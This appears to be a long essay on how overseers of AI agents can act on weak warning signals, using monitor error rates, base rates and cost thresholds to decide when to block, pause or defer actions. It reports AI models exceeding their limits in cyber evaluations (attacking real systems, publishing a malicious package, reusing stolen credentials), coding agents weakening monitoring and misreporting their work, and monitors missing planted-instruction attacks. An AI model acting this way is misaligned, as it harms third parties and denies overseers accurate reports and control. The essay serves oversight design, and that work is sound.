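# Weak advance signals of what an AI system is about to do, and how overseers can use them

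## Advance signals, intended actions and intervention

AI systems now answer customers, edit code and move money, tasks that once needed a person at the keyboard. Before such a system acts, there are often signs of what it is about to do, and overseers can use these signs to intervene. Most of the signs are weak. Overseers who rely on them will miss some bad actions and suspect some good ones, so they have to know when a doubtful warning is reason enough to intervene. This decision is now routine. On several plans of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, a classifier checks tool calls (requests to run a command or use an outside service) by default before they run, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

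Suppose a customer asks an online retailer for a $400 refund. The retailer's AI support agent has found an account under the customer's name and is about to send the money, which nobody can recall once it is sent. A monitoring program then warns that the account may belong to a different person with nearly the same name. The monitor does better than chance, but most of its past alarms were false. This case is invented, but its elements appear in published work. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support task with two look-alike customer accounts. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of how to grade agents' conduct, gives a refund agent rules that begin with verifying the customer's identity and require it to confirm eligibility before moving any money.

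### Terms and responses

An overseer is any person, team or program that can stop, pause or change an AI system's action. In the refund case, it is the monitoring program together with whoever answers its alarms. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the agent as a configured system with four parts: the model, the harness (the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and permissions), the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. The same model output can be harmless with one harness and lose money with another, so a prediction about the model alone is not enough to predict the financial result.

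An advance signal is anything observable before an action, or before its harm, that changes the probability of that action or harm. It may be a plan the agent states, its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts), the output of an activation probe (a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's internal activations), or unusual behaviour during a long task. A weak signal predicts better than chance but produces frequent false alarms, misses or both. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can detect a behaviour from the evidence a model produces. Stated plans have a further weakness because they may be cheap talk, the game theorist's term for messages that require no sacrifice from the sender and don't bind it to anything.

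Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention that aims to reduce risk. They count a wide range of things as intervention, from correcting one output to retraining the whole system. Retraining comes too late for a payment that is about to leave. For a single pending action the overseer has five responses:

- Allow the action.
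- Ask someone who may know more, such as the customer or a supervisor.
- Pause the action until a particular fact is settled.
- Replace it with a safer action that serves the same purpose.
- Block it.

The difference between blocking an action and deferring it matters, even though both stop the action for now. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports a case in which an agent had to assess a request to backdate a subscription refund when no proof of cancellation was available. The agent made every required check and issued no refund, but it scored zero because it reported that the refund should be blocked when the correct answer was to defer it. A customer whose proof turns up next week is owed different treatment from one with no claim. *MemTX* (2026), a protocol for agents' memory, enforces deferral in software by holding a refund call until the agent's belief that the customer is eligible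 has been either confirmed or withdrawn. Reversible calls go through without this check.

Responses can also escalate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that can refuse an agent's actions. After each refusal, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and calls in a human, or ends the process if no human is present.

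How much harm a mistaken "allow" does depends on how far the action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026), a method for preventing risky tool calls, scores reversibility between 0 and 1. A call with an exact inverse gets the full score. If another call can only compensate for the effect, the score drops by the loss that remains. A call that is reversible within some bound counts as reversible only while that bound holds. Calls that use something up permanently or have effects outside the system score zero, and the $400 refund is in this group. Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer must also have the authority and skill to act, and that the intervention must be feasible at that moment. Feasibility includes having enough lead time, which is the interval between an alarm and the onset of the failure or harm.

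### Four things a signal can be about

An alarm on the refund might concern what the agent intends, what it will do, whether its task will fail, or what harm will follow. These usually go together, but there are enough exceptions that an overseer has to know which one a given signal predicts.

*LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a trace from a retail benchmark in which an agent's announcement accurately described its plan but not the outcome. The agent said it would refund $989.70 for a returned tablet to the customer's Mastercard, and the customer agreed. Company policy did not allow this because the customer had paid with a gift card. A policy check rejected the refund, and the run went on to succeed.

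A task can fail without any wrong or harmful action. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a shopper who wanted to change an item in an order and then change the delivery address. With the shopper's agreement, the agent changed the item immediately. This moved the order into a status in which the agent could make no further changes, so the address stayed the same. A monitor looking for forbidden actions would not have detected this failure.

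Harm also depends on circumstances outside the action. If the stranger who receives the mistaken $400 payment sends it back, the retailer only has to apologize. Overseers mostly care about harm, but they use the other three as proxies because they are easier to observe in advance. This is reasonable, but a monitor's good record at forecasting failed tasks is not evidence that it forecasts harm.

### What it means for an AI system to intend something

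Intention is the hardest of the four to define. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality people attribute to them. Overseers need only a narrower notion of intention, one that covers the reasons for a choice but not inner experience.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, supply one. They describe an agent by its probabilities over causal models of the world and by its utilities, the numbers that rank outcomes for it. An agent intends an *action* if it had at least one alternative and expected none of the alternatives to turn out better. Intending to affect an *outcome* takes more. Roughly, the agent intends to affect O by doing a if, with O held at the value that a would give it, some alternative a′ becomes at least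 as good:

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O held as a would make it)

Here EU is expected utility, and a′ comes from a reference set of alternatives that the modeller picks. Because an agent may act for several reasons together, O can be part of a larger set of outcomes, but that set must be minimal, to exclude side effects.

For example, suppose the refund agent gets 10 points for closing the ticket and loses 1 for making the payment call, and its only alternative is to do nothing. Refunding is then worth 9 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the ticket were going to close anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and the agent would not refund, so closing the ticket was its reason for refunding. If the money were going to reach the look-alike account anyway but the ticket would stay open, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and the agent would still refund, so paying that account was not its reason. The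 agent causes the payment to a stranger without intending it, and even a perfectly accurate detector of bad intentions would miss it.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, correct a flaw in this account. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the intended value of an outcome as the best value that the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues consider a recommender program that gains whenever the user watches, and gains most when the user falls asleep with the app running. The older definition implies that the program intends the viewing only when the user is asleep, even though it cannot make the user fall asleep. Their own definition ties intention to particular outcomes in particular circumstances, and it implies that an agent can intend only what it can influence according to its own model of the world.

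They also turn the definition into a behavioural test that an overseer can use. The overseer guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent changes course. If it does, the outcome was among its reasons for acting. In CoinRun, a video game where a coin normally lies at the far end of the level, one trained agent kept running to the end even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places adapted. The language model GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for help and not to self-treat, but recommended aspirin when the user added that an ambulance was on its way. By this test, getting the user to medical help had been one of its aims.

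An overseer with a safe copy of the retailer's system could test the refund the same way, by editing the ticket to show that the customer already has the money, rerunning the agent, and checking whether it still issues the payment. If it doesn't, paying the customer was a reason for the call. If it does, the call has some other cause, or the agent never read the ticket.

That last ambiguity limits the test. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the prompt was edited so that the user mentioned already knowing how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have identified the text as being about explosives until the edit named them, so the teaching was unintentional. Alternatively, it may have already identified the subject, and the edit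 shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The teaching may then have been intentional. The test alone cannot show which explanation is right. It matches the definition based on beliefs and utilities only for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its action only when the new one is strictly better. No one has shown that language models meet these conditions.

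The answer also depends on how the modeller describes the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone choosing between two jobs with equal pay, one of which would impress a girlfriend. Someone who takes that job intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is the other job. An overseer who claims that an agent "intended" a refund should therefore be able to name the alternative they are comparing the agent's action with.

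### When the direction of an action is enough

An overseer can often act well without knowing what an agent intends. It may be enough to know the action's direction, meaning the broad class it falls in, such as inside or outside the agent's authority, rather than its exact content. Anthropic lists four reasons why a coding agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake about what an action will affect, hostile instructions planted in something the agent reads, and a misaligned model with a goal of its own. In all four cases, the defence is to block the action. If an agent is about to send a project's stored settings, which can include passwords, to an unknown outside address that the user never mentioned, the overseer can block the message without knowing what prompted it or exactly which settings it contains.

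Knowing only the direction of an AI system's next action is enough when the overseer would respond the same way to nearly every action in that class, or when the response disrupts so little that applying it to the exceptions hardly matters. A short pause can be mild enough for this where a block would not be.

Intervening on a whole class of actions fails when the class includes both harmless and harmful ones. A $400 refund to the right customer and a $400 refund to a look-alike customer are both refunds, so a retailer that blocks the class also blocks legitimate refunds. The overseer needs a finer class, such as refunds to an account that does not match the order. Finer classes can mislead too. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) includes a test with a customer who has complained four times about receiving the wrong item. The customer looks like a serial complainer, but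 internal notes trace every error to one warehouse worker, and the correct action is to approve the refund with an apology and $50 in credit. The class "refund to a suspicious customer" describes this action accurately but would lead an overseer to block it.

Anthropic's experience with its classifier suggests that the hard part of judging what an agent is about to do is deciding whether the user has authorised it. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger, for instance that a command would overwrite a project's history. But it wrongly treated a vague earlier request, such as "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), as consent to that command. A version that was given only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

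### Three hard cases

An agent may not yet have settled on a plan for an overseer to detect. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a customer who wants refunds on two orders, each sent to the payment method used for the other, but who will accept refunds to the original methods if the swap is not allowed. One agent settled on the swap before it had established what the policy permitted. A better agent was right to keep both options open until it had answered that question. While both are open, there is no fact about which one the agent intends. Ward and colleagues cite Hal Ashton's conditions for a definition of intent suitable for algorithms, which include that a future result of future actions counts as intended only if there is a commitment to act for it. A probe for the intended option would find nothing stable here. The overseer can still forecast the action by rerunning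 the agent several times from the same point and counting how often it chooses each option. It is also already clear that money will be paid out, since both options involve refunds.

An AI system can change its plan after an advance signal appears. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised a company's application. It then worked out that the machine had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. If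 overseers had predicted further attacks at the moment of the break-in, they would have been right about the model's aim at that point but wrong about what it did next. In four runs, an older model, Opus 4.7, also recognised in its reasoning text that the target was real, but it continued the attack. Recognising a real target therefore preceded stopping in one case and continuing in the others, though Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

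An overseer should therefore note when a signal of intention was read and rely on it less as time passes. The alarm can also cause the system to change course. If the refund agent drops the payment after a pause, nobody has seen what it would have done without the pause, so the overseer cannot simply count the alarm as right or wrong.

In another of the three incidents, the model Mythos 5 caused harm while believing it was authorised. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack, but it then concluded again that everything around it was simulated.

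On the accounts above, the model intended the break-in as a means to its goal, but did not intend to harm a real company. Both papers use the example of a man who plans to kill his uncle and, on the way there, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead, but did not intend that death. A search for hostile intent would have found little in these runs, and Anthropic reports no evidence that any model pursued a goal of its own. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own models, and it was arranging an outside review when it published. The direction of the model's actions was a better guide. To register with PyPI, the model had tried to get a phone number, then money to pay for one, then an email account, and none of this belongs in a sealed exercise. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic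 had left off the safeguards it puts on its public models, and it believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

Smaller versions of this case occur in refund work. The customer with the Mastercard agreed to something the policy did not allow. In one task of *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, the operator instructs the agent to tell customers that a refused refund is "with Finance" when nobody has sent it there, and an agent that obeys misleads the customer. One party's approval therefore may not settle whether an action harms another. Zhu and Cai point out that a correct tool call does not show that the action was authorised, and they distinguish the people an action affects from those who delegated it.

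### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence warrants intervention. How much weight the overseer should give one alarm depends on three quantities. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases in which the signal raises an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases in which it does. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful.

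Suppose the retailer's agent prepares 10,000 refunds, 100 of which would go to the wrong person, and the monitor has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Wrong refund | Correct refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 575 alarms, 80 are right, or about 14%. The monitor is still useful, because an alarm raises the probability of a wrong refund from 1% to 14%, and silence lowers it to about 0.2%. The likelihood ratio, which is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, measures the strength of an alarm. Here it is 16, so an alarm raises the odds of a wrong refund from 1:99 to 16:99. Whether that justifies holding up a payment depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

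Many signals give a score rather than a yes-or-no alarm, and the overseer chooses the score at which to react. A common summary of such signals is the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A signal can rank cases well and still assign a 90% probability to events that happen a third of the time.

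Anthropic reports that its classifier's fast filter, which is set to err towards blocking, blocked 8.5% of harmless tool calls and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a set of real overeager actions. Adding a slower second check of the calls the filter flagged cut the share of harmless calls blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous calls missed to 17%. The set held only 52 dangerous actions, so that 17% is about nine misses. These rates alone don't show how often a block is correct, because that also depends on how common dangerous calls are in daily use. About 68% of the full system's blocks would be correct if one call in a hundred were dangerous, but only about 17% if one in a thousand were.

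## When a weak signal justifies intervening

A monitor can be worth using even if only 17% of its blocks are correct. That means about five mistaken blocks for each correct one, which is a good tradeoff if a correct block prevents a serious loss and a mistaken one wastes a minute. An overseer who knows how bad each kind of error is can calculate how probable harm must be to justify blocking.

### The threshold

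Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, given everything the overseer has observed. L is the loss if a harmful action goes through, and C is the cost of blocking a harmless one. Correct decisions cost nothing. Allowing the action then has an expected loss of pL, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p)C. Blocking is better when

pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(C + L).

If L is 20 times C, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so an overseer should block an action that has a 94% chance of being harmless. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to alerts in a security operations centre, in place of fixed cut-offs such as 50%.

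Overseers often know a monitor's error rates and the base rate, b, but not p itself. Before any alarm, the odds of harm are b/(1 − b), and an alarm multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. The probability p exceeds C/(C + L) exactly when the odds exceed C/L. So if the overseer would otherwise allow the action, an alarm changes the decision only when

likelihood ratio > (C/L) × (1 − b)/b.

An alarm has to be stronger to justify intervening when mistaken blocks do a lot of damage and when harm is rare. For rare harms, halving the base rate doubles the strength required.

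In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a similar rule for an agent that can either act on its own prediction or hand the decision to a human. Their model assumes that the loss from using the human's time is the same whether or not the agent was wrong, so the agent should escalate when its probability of error exceeds the loss from escalating divided by the loss from an error. If an error is 20 times as bad as escalating, the threshold is 5% instead of 4.8%. An overconfident agent acts in cases it should have escalated, and they prove that a constant bias in the agent's probability estimates raises the expected loss, with a larger bias raising it more.

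Their experiments show why an overseer should set the threshold explicitly. They gave eight language models predictions of known accuracy and measured the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. The models hadn't been told how bad a mistake was compared with escalating, so neither figure is wrong, but a company that swapped one model for the other would change its tolerance for error without deciding to. When the researchers said that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold, the small model Qwen3.5-9B made the correct choice 63.9% of the time, barely up from 62.0%. Adding extended reasoning raised this to 78.8%. Training the model to write out the calculation behind the threshold brought it to almost 100%, even on a kind of decision absent from the training data, though it still needed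 to be given the accuracy figure.

### Ten thousand refunds

Suppose the retailer's agent prepares 10,000 refunds, and 1% of them would go to the wrong person. Each wrong refund costs $100, and each correct refund that the retailer blocks costs $5 in staff time and goodwill. Suppose also that the retailer has two monitors. The account monitor compares the account with the order, and it flags 70% of wrong refunds and 5% of correct ones. The wording monitor checks the agent's messages for signs of doubt, and it flags 20% of wrong refunds and 10% of correct ones.

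| Policy | Wrong refunds sent | Correct refunds blocked | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 100 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Block everything | 0 | 9,900 | $49,500 |
| Block on the account monitor's alarms | 30 | 495 | $5,475 |
| Block on the wording monitor's alarms | 80 | 990 | $12,950 |

Of the account monitor's 565 alarms, 70 (12.4%) are right. That rate is poor by everyday standards but well above the 4.8% threshold, and acting on the alarms cuts the loss almost in half. The costs and base rate require a likelihood ratio of at least 4.95, and the account monitor's is 14.

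The wording monitor has a likelihood ratio of 2, so an alarm doubles the odds that a refund is wrong, but this raises the probability only from 1% to 2%. A retailer that blocks the refunds the monitor flags loses $2,950 more than one that switches the monitor off.

In decision theory, the value of a signal is the expected loss from the best decision without it minus the expected loss from the best decisions with it. For the account monitor this is $4,525, or about 45 cents per refund, which is the most the retailer should pay to run it. A signal has value only if some reading of it would change what the overseer does. The wording monitor's value is zero because the retailer's best response is the same whether or not it raises an alarm. For a single decision-maker, the value cannot be negative, because they can always ignore the signal. But extra information can hurt when another party reacts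 to what the overseer knows.

### Cheaper responses

The wording monitor becomes useful if the retailer can respond with something milder than a block. Suppose a pause costs $1.50 when the refund is correct, and a reviewer catches every wrong refund during the pause. The required likelihood ratio falls to 1.485, and the wording monitor's ratio is higher than that. Pausing on its 1,010 alarms stops 20 wrong refunds and costs $1,485 in needless delays, so the total loss is $9,485, a saving of $515. Pausing every refund would cost $14,850, so the saving depends on using the monitor to select which refunds to pause.

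This calculation depends heavily on how many harmful actions the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches a fraction r of them, the required likelihood ratio is 1.485/r. In an Anthropic experiment on human review, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused commands during a coding session. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. At that rate, an alarm would need a likelihood ratio of about 11 to justify a pause. For the wording monitor's alarm to justify one, the reviewer would have to catch at least 74% of wrong refunds.

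The testers were working on code that was not theirs, and the dangerous command came among routine ones. A reviewer who knows that a monitor has raised an alarm may look harder, but 98% of the wording monitor's alarms are false, so the reviewer would soon come to expect a false alarm. The testers' performance declined in this way, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose reliability falls as escalations accumulate. In this model, every needless pause also makes later pauses less effective, and the best threshold depends on how many actions the monitor has already sent to review.

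The reviewer can be a classifier instead of a person. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and that rate did not fall as sessions got longer. With a reviewer that reliable, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 1.7 would be enough to justify a pause, if we ignore the reviewer's own false alarms.

The right threshold for a signal depends on how overseers will respond to it. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests an activation probe for detecting tool calls that leak information. With the threshold set to flag a nominal 5% of calls, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. Reviewing each flagged call may be manageable, but halting the agent at every flag would end more than half of the episodes early. A stricter threshold, meant for halting, flagged only 0.1% of calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak, but it caught just 26% of leaking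 episodes by their first leak.

### When blocking is the default

So far, the overseer would have allowed the action if there had been no alarm. Now suppose the retailer sets aside 10,000 refunds to customers whose names are similar to others in its records, and 10% of these would go to the wrong person. That exceeds the 4.8% threshold, so without a monitor the retailer does best to block them all, at a cost of $45,000. A monitor can change that decision only when it raises no alarm, because the retailer would block the refund anyway.

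The likelihood ratio of a monitor's silence is the share of harmful cases it misses divided by the share of harmless cases it passes. Silence justifies releasing a refund only if this ratio is *below* (C/L) × (1 − b)/b, which is 0.45 here. The account monitor misses 30% of wrong refunds and passes 95% of correct ones, so its ratio is 0.32. Releasing the refunds it passes cuts the loss from $45,000 to $32,250. The wording monitor's ratio is 0.89, so its silence is too weak to justify releasing any refunds.

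Anthropic made a change of this kind to Claude Code, which originally asked the user by default before running a command or modifying a file. In auto mode, a command runs unless the classifier flags it, so the main drawback is that the classifier missed 17% of overeager actions. Anthropic says the classifier is a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission prompts altogether, but arguably a step back for those who checked every command carefully. The later experiment suggests that few users check that carefully.

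### How common harm is

An overseer can't apply the rule without some idea of the base rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* estimates it for coding agents from 8,600 real sessions. A language model judged each transcript against a written rubric, and another model argued against every verdict of severe misconduct. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion, meaning the agent weakened monitoring or review without permission in a flagrant or consequential way. Severe overselling, in which the agent misrepresented the state of its work, occurred in 1.8%. In one case, the agent's tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each question and saved these choices in the project as the user's decisions.

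These are rates per session, but an overseer who blocks single actions needs the rate per action, which is much lower. If a session has 100 actions and a bad session contains one bad action, 1.9% of sessions becomes 0.019% of actions. With L at 20 times C, an alarm would then need a likelihood ratio of 263. Anthropic's published error rates give its full classifier a ratio of about 208, which is too low. But Anthropic also reports that a mistaken block usually leads to only a single retry. If that makes L 200 times C, the required ratio falls to 26, well below the classifier's 208.

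The classifier's fast filter has a likelihood ratio of only 11 and would fail in both cases if its alarms directly triggered a block. Because they trigger only the slower check, which uses few resources, a much weaker alarm is enough. These calculations are rough because the two sources count different kinds of misconduct and the session length is assumed.

The number of alarms is a poor guide to the base rate. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a refusal by the classifier, and presents this as evidence that the classifier does real work. A count of refusals can't separate prevented harm from false alarms, however. If a is the share of cases that raise an alarm, the base rate is

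b = (a − false-positive rate)/(true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

The account monitor raises an alarm on 5.65% of refunds, so the formula gives a base rate of 0.65/65, or 1%. If the monitor's false-positive rate is really 5.5% instead of 5%, the estimate falls to 0.23%. When harm is rare, small errors in the false-positive rate make the estimate unreliable, so someone has to examine a sample of cases directly.

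### When one signal is better for everyone

The account monitor is worth more to the retailer than the wording monitor, and it would be worth at least as much to any other overseer, whatever their losses and base rate. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) worked out when such a claim holds. Blackwell's "experiment" is any signal whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. Signal A is more informative than signal B if, whatever actions are available, an overseer using A can achieve every pair of expected losses (one for harmful cases, one for harmless cases) that they could achieve using B.

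This is equivalent to B being a garbled copy of A, a condition that does not involve decisions. An overseer who has only the account monitor could imitate the wording monitor by sounding a new alarm after a random 24.6% of the account monitor's alarms and a random 9.2% of its silences. The new alarm would sound for 20% of wrong refunds and 10% of correct ones, the same rates as the wording monitor. With the account monitor and a source of random numbers, the overseer can therefore do anything they could do with the wording monitor.

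The converse, that a garbling must exist if A is at least as good as B in every decision, is harder to prove. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves it with a game. The first player picks a garbling of A. The second picks a rule for acting on the signal, with losses between 0 and 1, and tries to make the garbled A perform worse than B. If A is at least as good as B in every decision, the first player can answer any given rule with a garbling that holds the second player's gain to zero or less. In equilibrium, a single garbling does this against every rule. Under that garbling, no signal reading can be more likely than it is under B in any state. If one were, the second player could attach a loss to that reading in that state alone and gain. Since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, no reading can be less likely than under B either, so the garbled A is identical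 to B.

*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) notes that when there are only two states, such as harmful and harmless, comparing signals depends only on the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. A yes-or-no monitor A is therefore better for everyone than monitor B if A's alarm is at least as strong evidence of harm as B's, and its silence is at least as strong evidence of harmlessness. Many pairs of monitors fail this test. Suppose the retailer also has a blocklist of accounts involved in earlier mix-ups, which catches 30% of wrong refunds and flags only 0.1% of correct ones.

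| Monitor | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Likelihood ratio of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Account monitor | 14 | 0.32 |
| Blocklist | 300 | 0.70 |
| Wording monitor | 2 | 0.89 |

Neither monitor is better for everyone, because the blocklist's alarm is stronger evidence of trouble, while the account monitor's silence is stronger evidence of safety. With the original costs and a 1% base rate, the account monitor reduces the loss to $5,475 and the blocklist to $7,050. If a mistaken block costs $50 instead of $5, an alarm justifies blocking only if its likelihood ratio is at least 49.5. The account monitor's alarm falls short of that, so the monitor becomes worthless, but the blocklist still cuts the loss from $10,000 to $7,495.

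Most pairs of real monitors are like this, because designers usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Neither version of Anthropic's check is better for every user. The slower one raised the likelihood ratio of an alarm from 11 to 208, but it also raised the likelihood ratio of no alarm from 0.07 to 0.17, which makes the absence of an alarm less reassuring.

A single score such as the AUROC compares every pair of positive and negative cases, so it can hide poor detection at low false-alarm rates. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested an activation monitor on agents that had read an attacker's planted instructions. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in ten attempts. Gao had required at least 40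 such cases and so calls the test too small, but zero out of 38 is still a bad result for a monitor with that AUROC.

Theorists have looked for orderings that rank more pairs of signals. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes one by the statistician Erich Lehmann, which considers only decisions where higher actions suit higher states, as when stronger interventions suit worse harms. This can help when harm comes in several degrees. It does not help when the only possibilities are harmful and harmless, because any real choice between two responses then already fits Lehmann's restriction. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a practical alternative: fix one decision problem and calculate each signal's value in it. This is the better approach for an overseer who knows roughly how bad each kind of error would be.

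### When nobody knows the costs or the base rate

All of this requires values for L and b. A retailer can estimate both from past refunds, but a company that worries about an agent destroying all its backups has no such record. A critic can fairly object that the company's threshold is made up, because it is calculated from two made-up numbers.

The overseer doesn't need exact values, though, only to know which side of the threshold they fall on. When b is small, the condition for blocking is close to

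likelihood ratio × b × L > C,

so what matters is the product of b and L, the expected loss per action. Take a monitor whose alarms have a likelihood ratio of 14, and let a mistaken block cost $5. If one action in a million would destroy the backups, blocking on an alarm pays when the loss exceeds about $357,000. A company may have no idea whether losing its backups would cost $5 million or $500 million and still be certain that it would cost more than that. If the base rate might be as low as one in a billion, the break-even loss rises to $357 million and the answer is no longer clear. A pause costing 50 cents, with a reliable reviewer, brings it back down to about $36 million.

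Researchers can also report results for a range of costs and let readers choose. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does this for a model that recommends whether a donated kidney should stay in the standard allocation sequence or leave it. It fixes seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, which move the decision threshold from 91% to 10%. People who disagree about the costs can still agree on a policy that does well across the whole range.

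An overseer who is unsure of the base rate could also average over the possibilities, which is the standard Bayesian approach. If the retailer thinks that rates of one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million are equally likely, the average is about one in 297. With the original costs, an alarm then needs a likelihood ratio of 14.8 to justify intervening, and the account monitor's ratio of 14 is slightly too low. If the retailer gives the one-in-100 rate a 40% chance instead of 33%, the required ratio drops to 12.4 and the monitor's alarm is strong enough. Almost all of the average comes from the highest guess, so the decision depends on how probable the retailer considers that guess, and this is where the critic's objection is strongest.

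A worst-case rule doesn't require the overseer to assign probabilities to possible base rates. The overseer chooses a range of base rates and picks the policy whose largest expected loss over that range is smallest. For 10,000 refunds and a base rate between 0.01% and 10%, the largest expected loss is $100,000 from allowing everything, almost $50,000 from blocking everything, and $32,250 from blocking when the account monitor raises an alarm, so the overseer would follow the monitor. But if a wrong refund costs $10,000, the largest expected loss from following the monitor is $3 million. The overseer would then block everything, even though following the monitor would cost only about $5,500 if the base rate were really 0.01%. If the rule is applied to everything an agent does, a large enough loss per wrong action leads the overseer to shut the agent down.

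Intervening on a weak signal works better for a narrow class of actions that users seldom need. For example, Anthropic's auto mode classifier is designed never to approve "hard denies", which include sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants to do one of these things must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Blackwell's ordering holds under both kinds of uncertainty. He proved in 1951 that a more informative signal also never has a higher worst-case loss, whatever the decision problem. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) extends the comparison to decision-makers who hold a set of possible base rates instead of one, for whom a more informative signal is still at least as good. An overseer who can replace a monitor with a more informative one at no extra cost should do so without waiting for better estimates of L or b.

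An overseer can also choose a threshold without knowing L or b by capping the false-alarm rate. Gao describes setting a maximum rate and then picking the threshold that catches the most harmful cases within it. The overseer needs enough harmless cases to show that the monitor stays within the cap. For 95% confidence in a 5% cap, Gao calculates a minimum of 59 independent harmless cases. The same formula gives 299 for a 1% cap and 2,995 for a 0.1% cap. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 were available, too few even for a 10% cap, so the monitoring system set no threshold. In the test with planted instructions, thresholds meant to hold false alarms to 10% produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. The overseer must also decide whether the cap applies to each step or to the whole task, because a 5% false-alarm rate per step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten steps if the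 errors are independent.

A cap limits false alarms, but a monitor that stays within it can still cost more than it saves. With a 5% cap, the retailer might block 495 correct refunds out of 10,000, at a cost of $2,475. If 100 of the refunds are wrong, stopping 25 of them covers that cost. If only one is wrong, the retailer can lose about $2,400.

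## Stated plans, self-predictions and written reasoning

The error rates of the retailer's monitors were assumptions, but someone has to measure the error rates of a real signal. The easiest signals to collect are things the AI system writes: a plan it submits for approval, its answer when asked what it would do, and its chain of thought. A system could misstate any of these on purpose. They are also sometimes wrong without any intent to mislead, and these unintentional errors are already large enough to affect an overseer's decisions.

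### Plans submitted for approval

A plan should predict what an agent does because it stays in the agent's context, the text the model reads before choosing each action. An agent that has written "check the order, then refund the original card" rereads that sentence before every tool call, which makes matching calls more likely. An overseer who approves the plan is relying on its influence to last until the task is finished.

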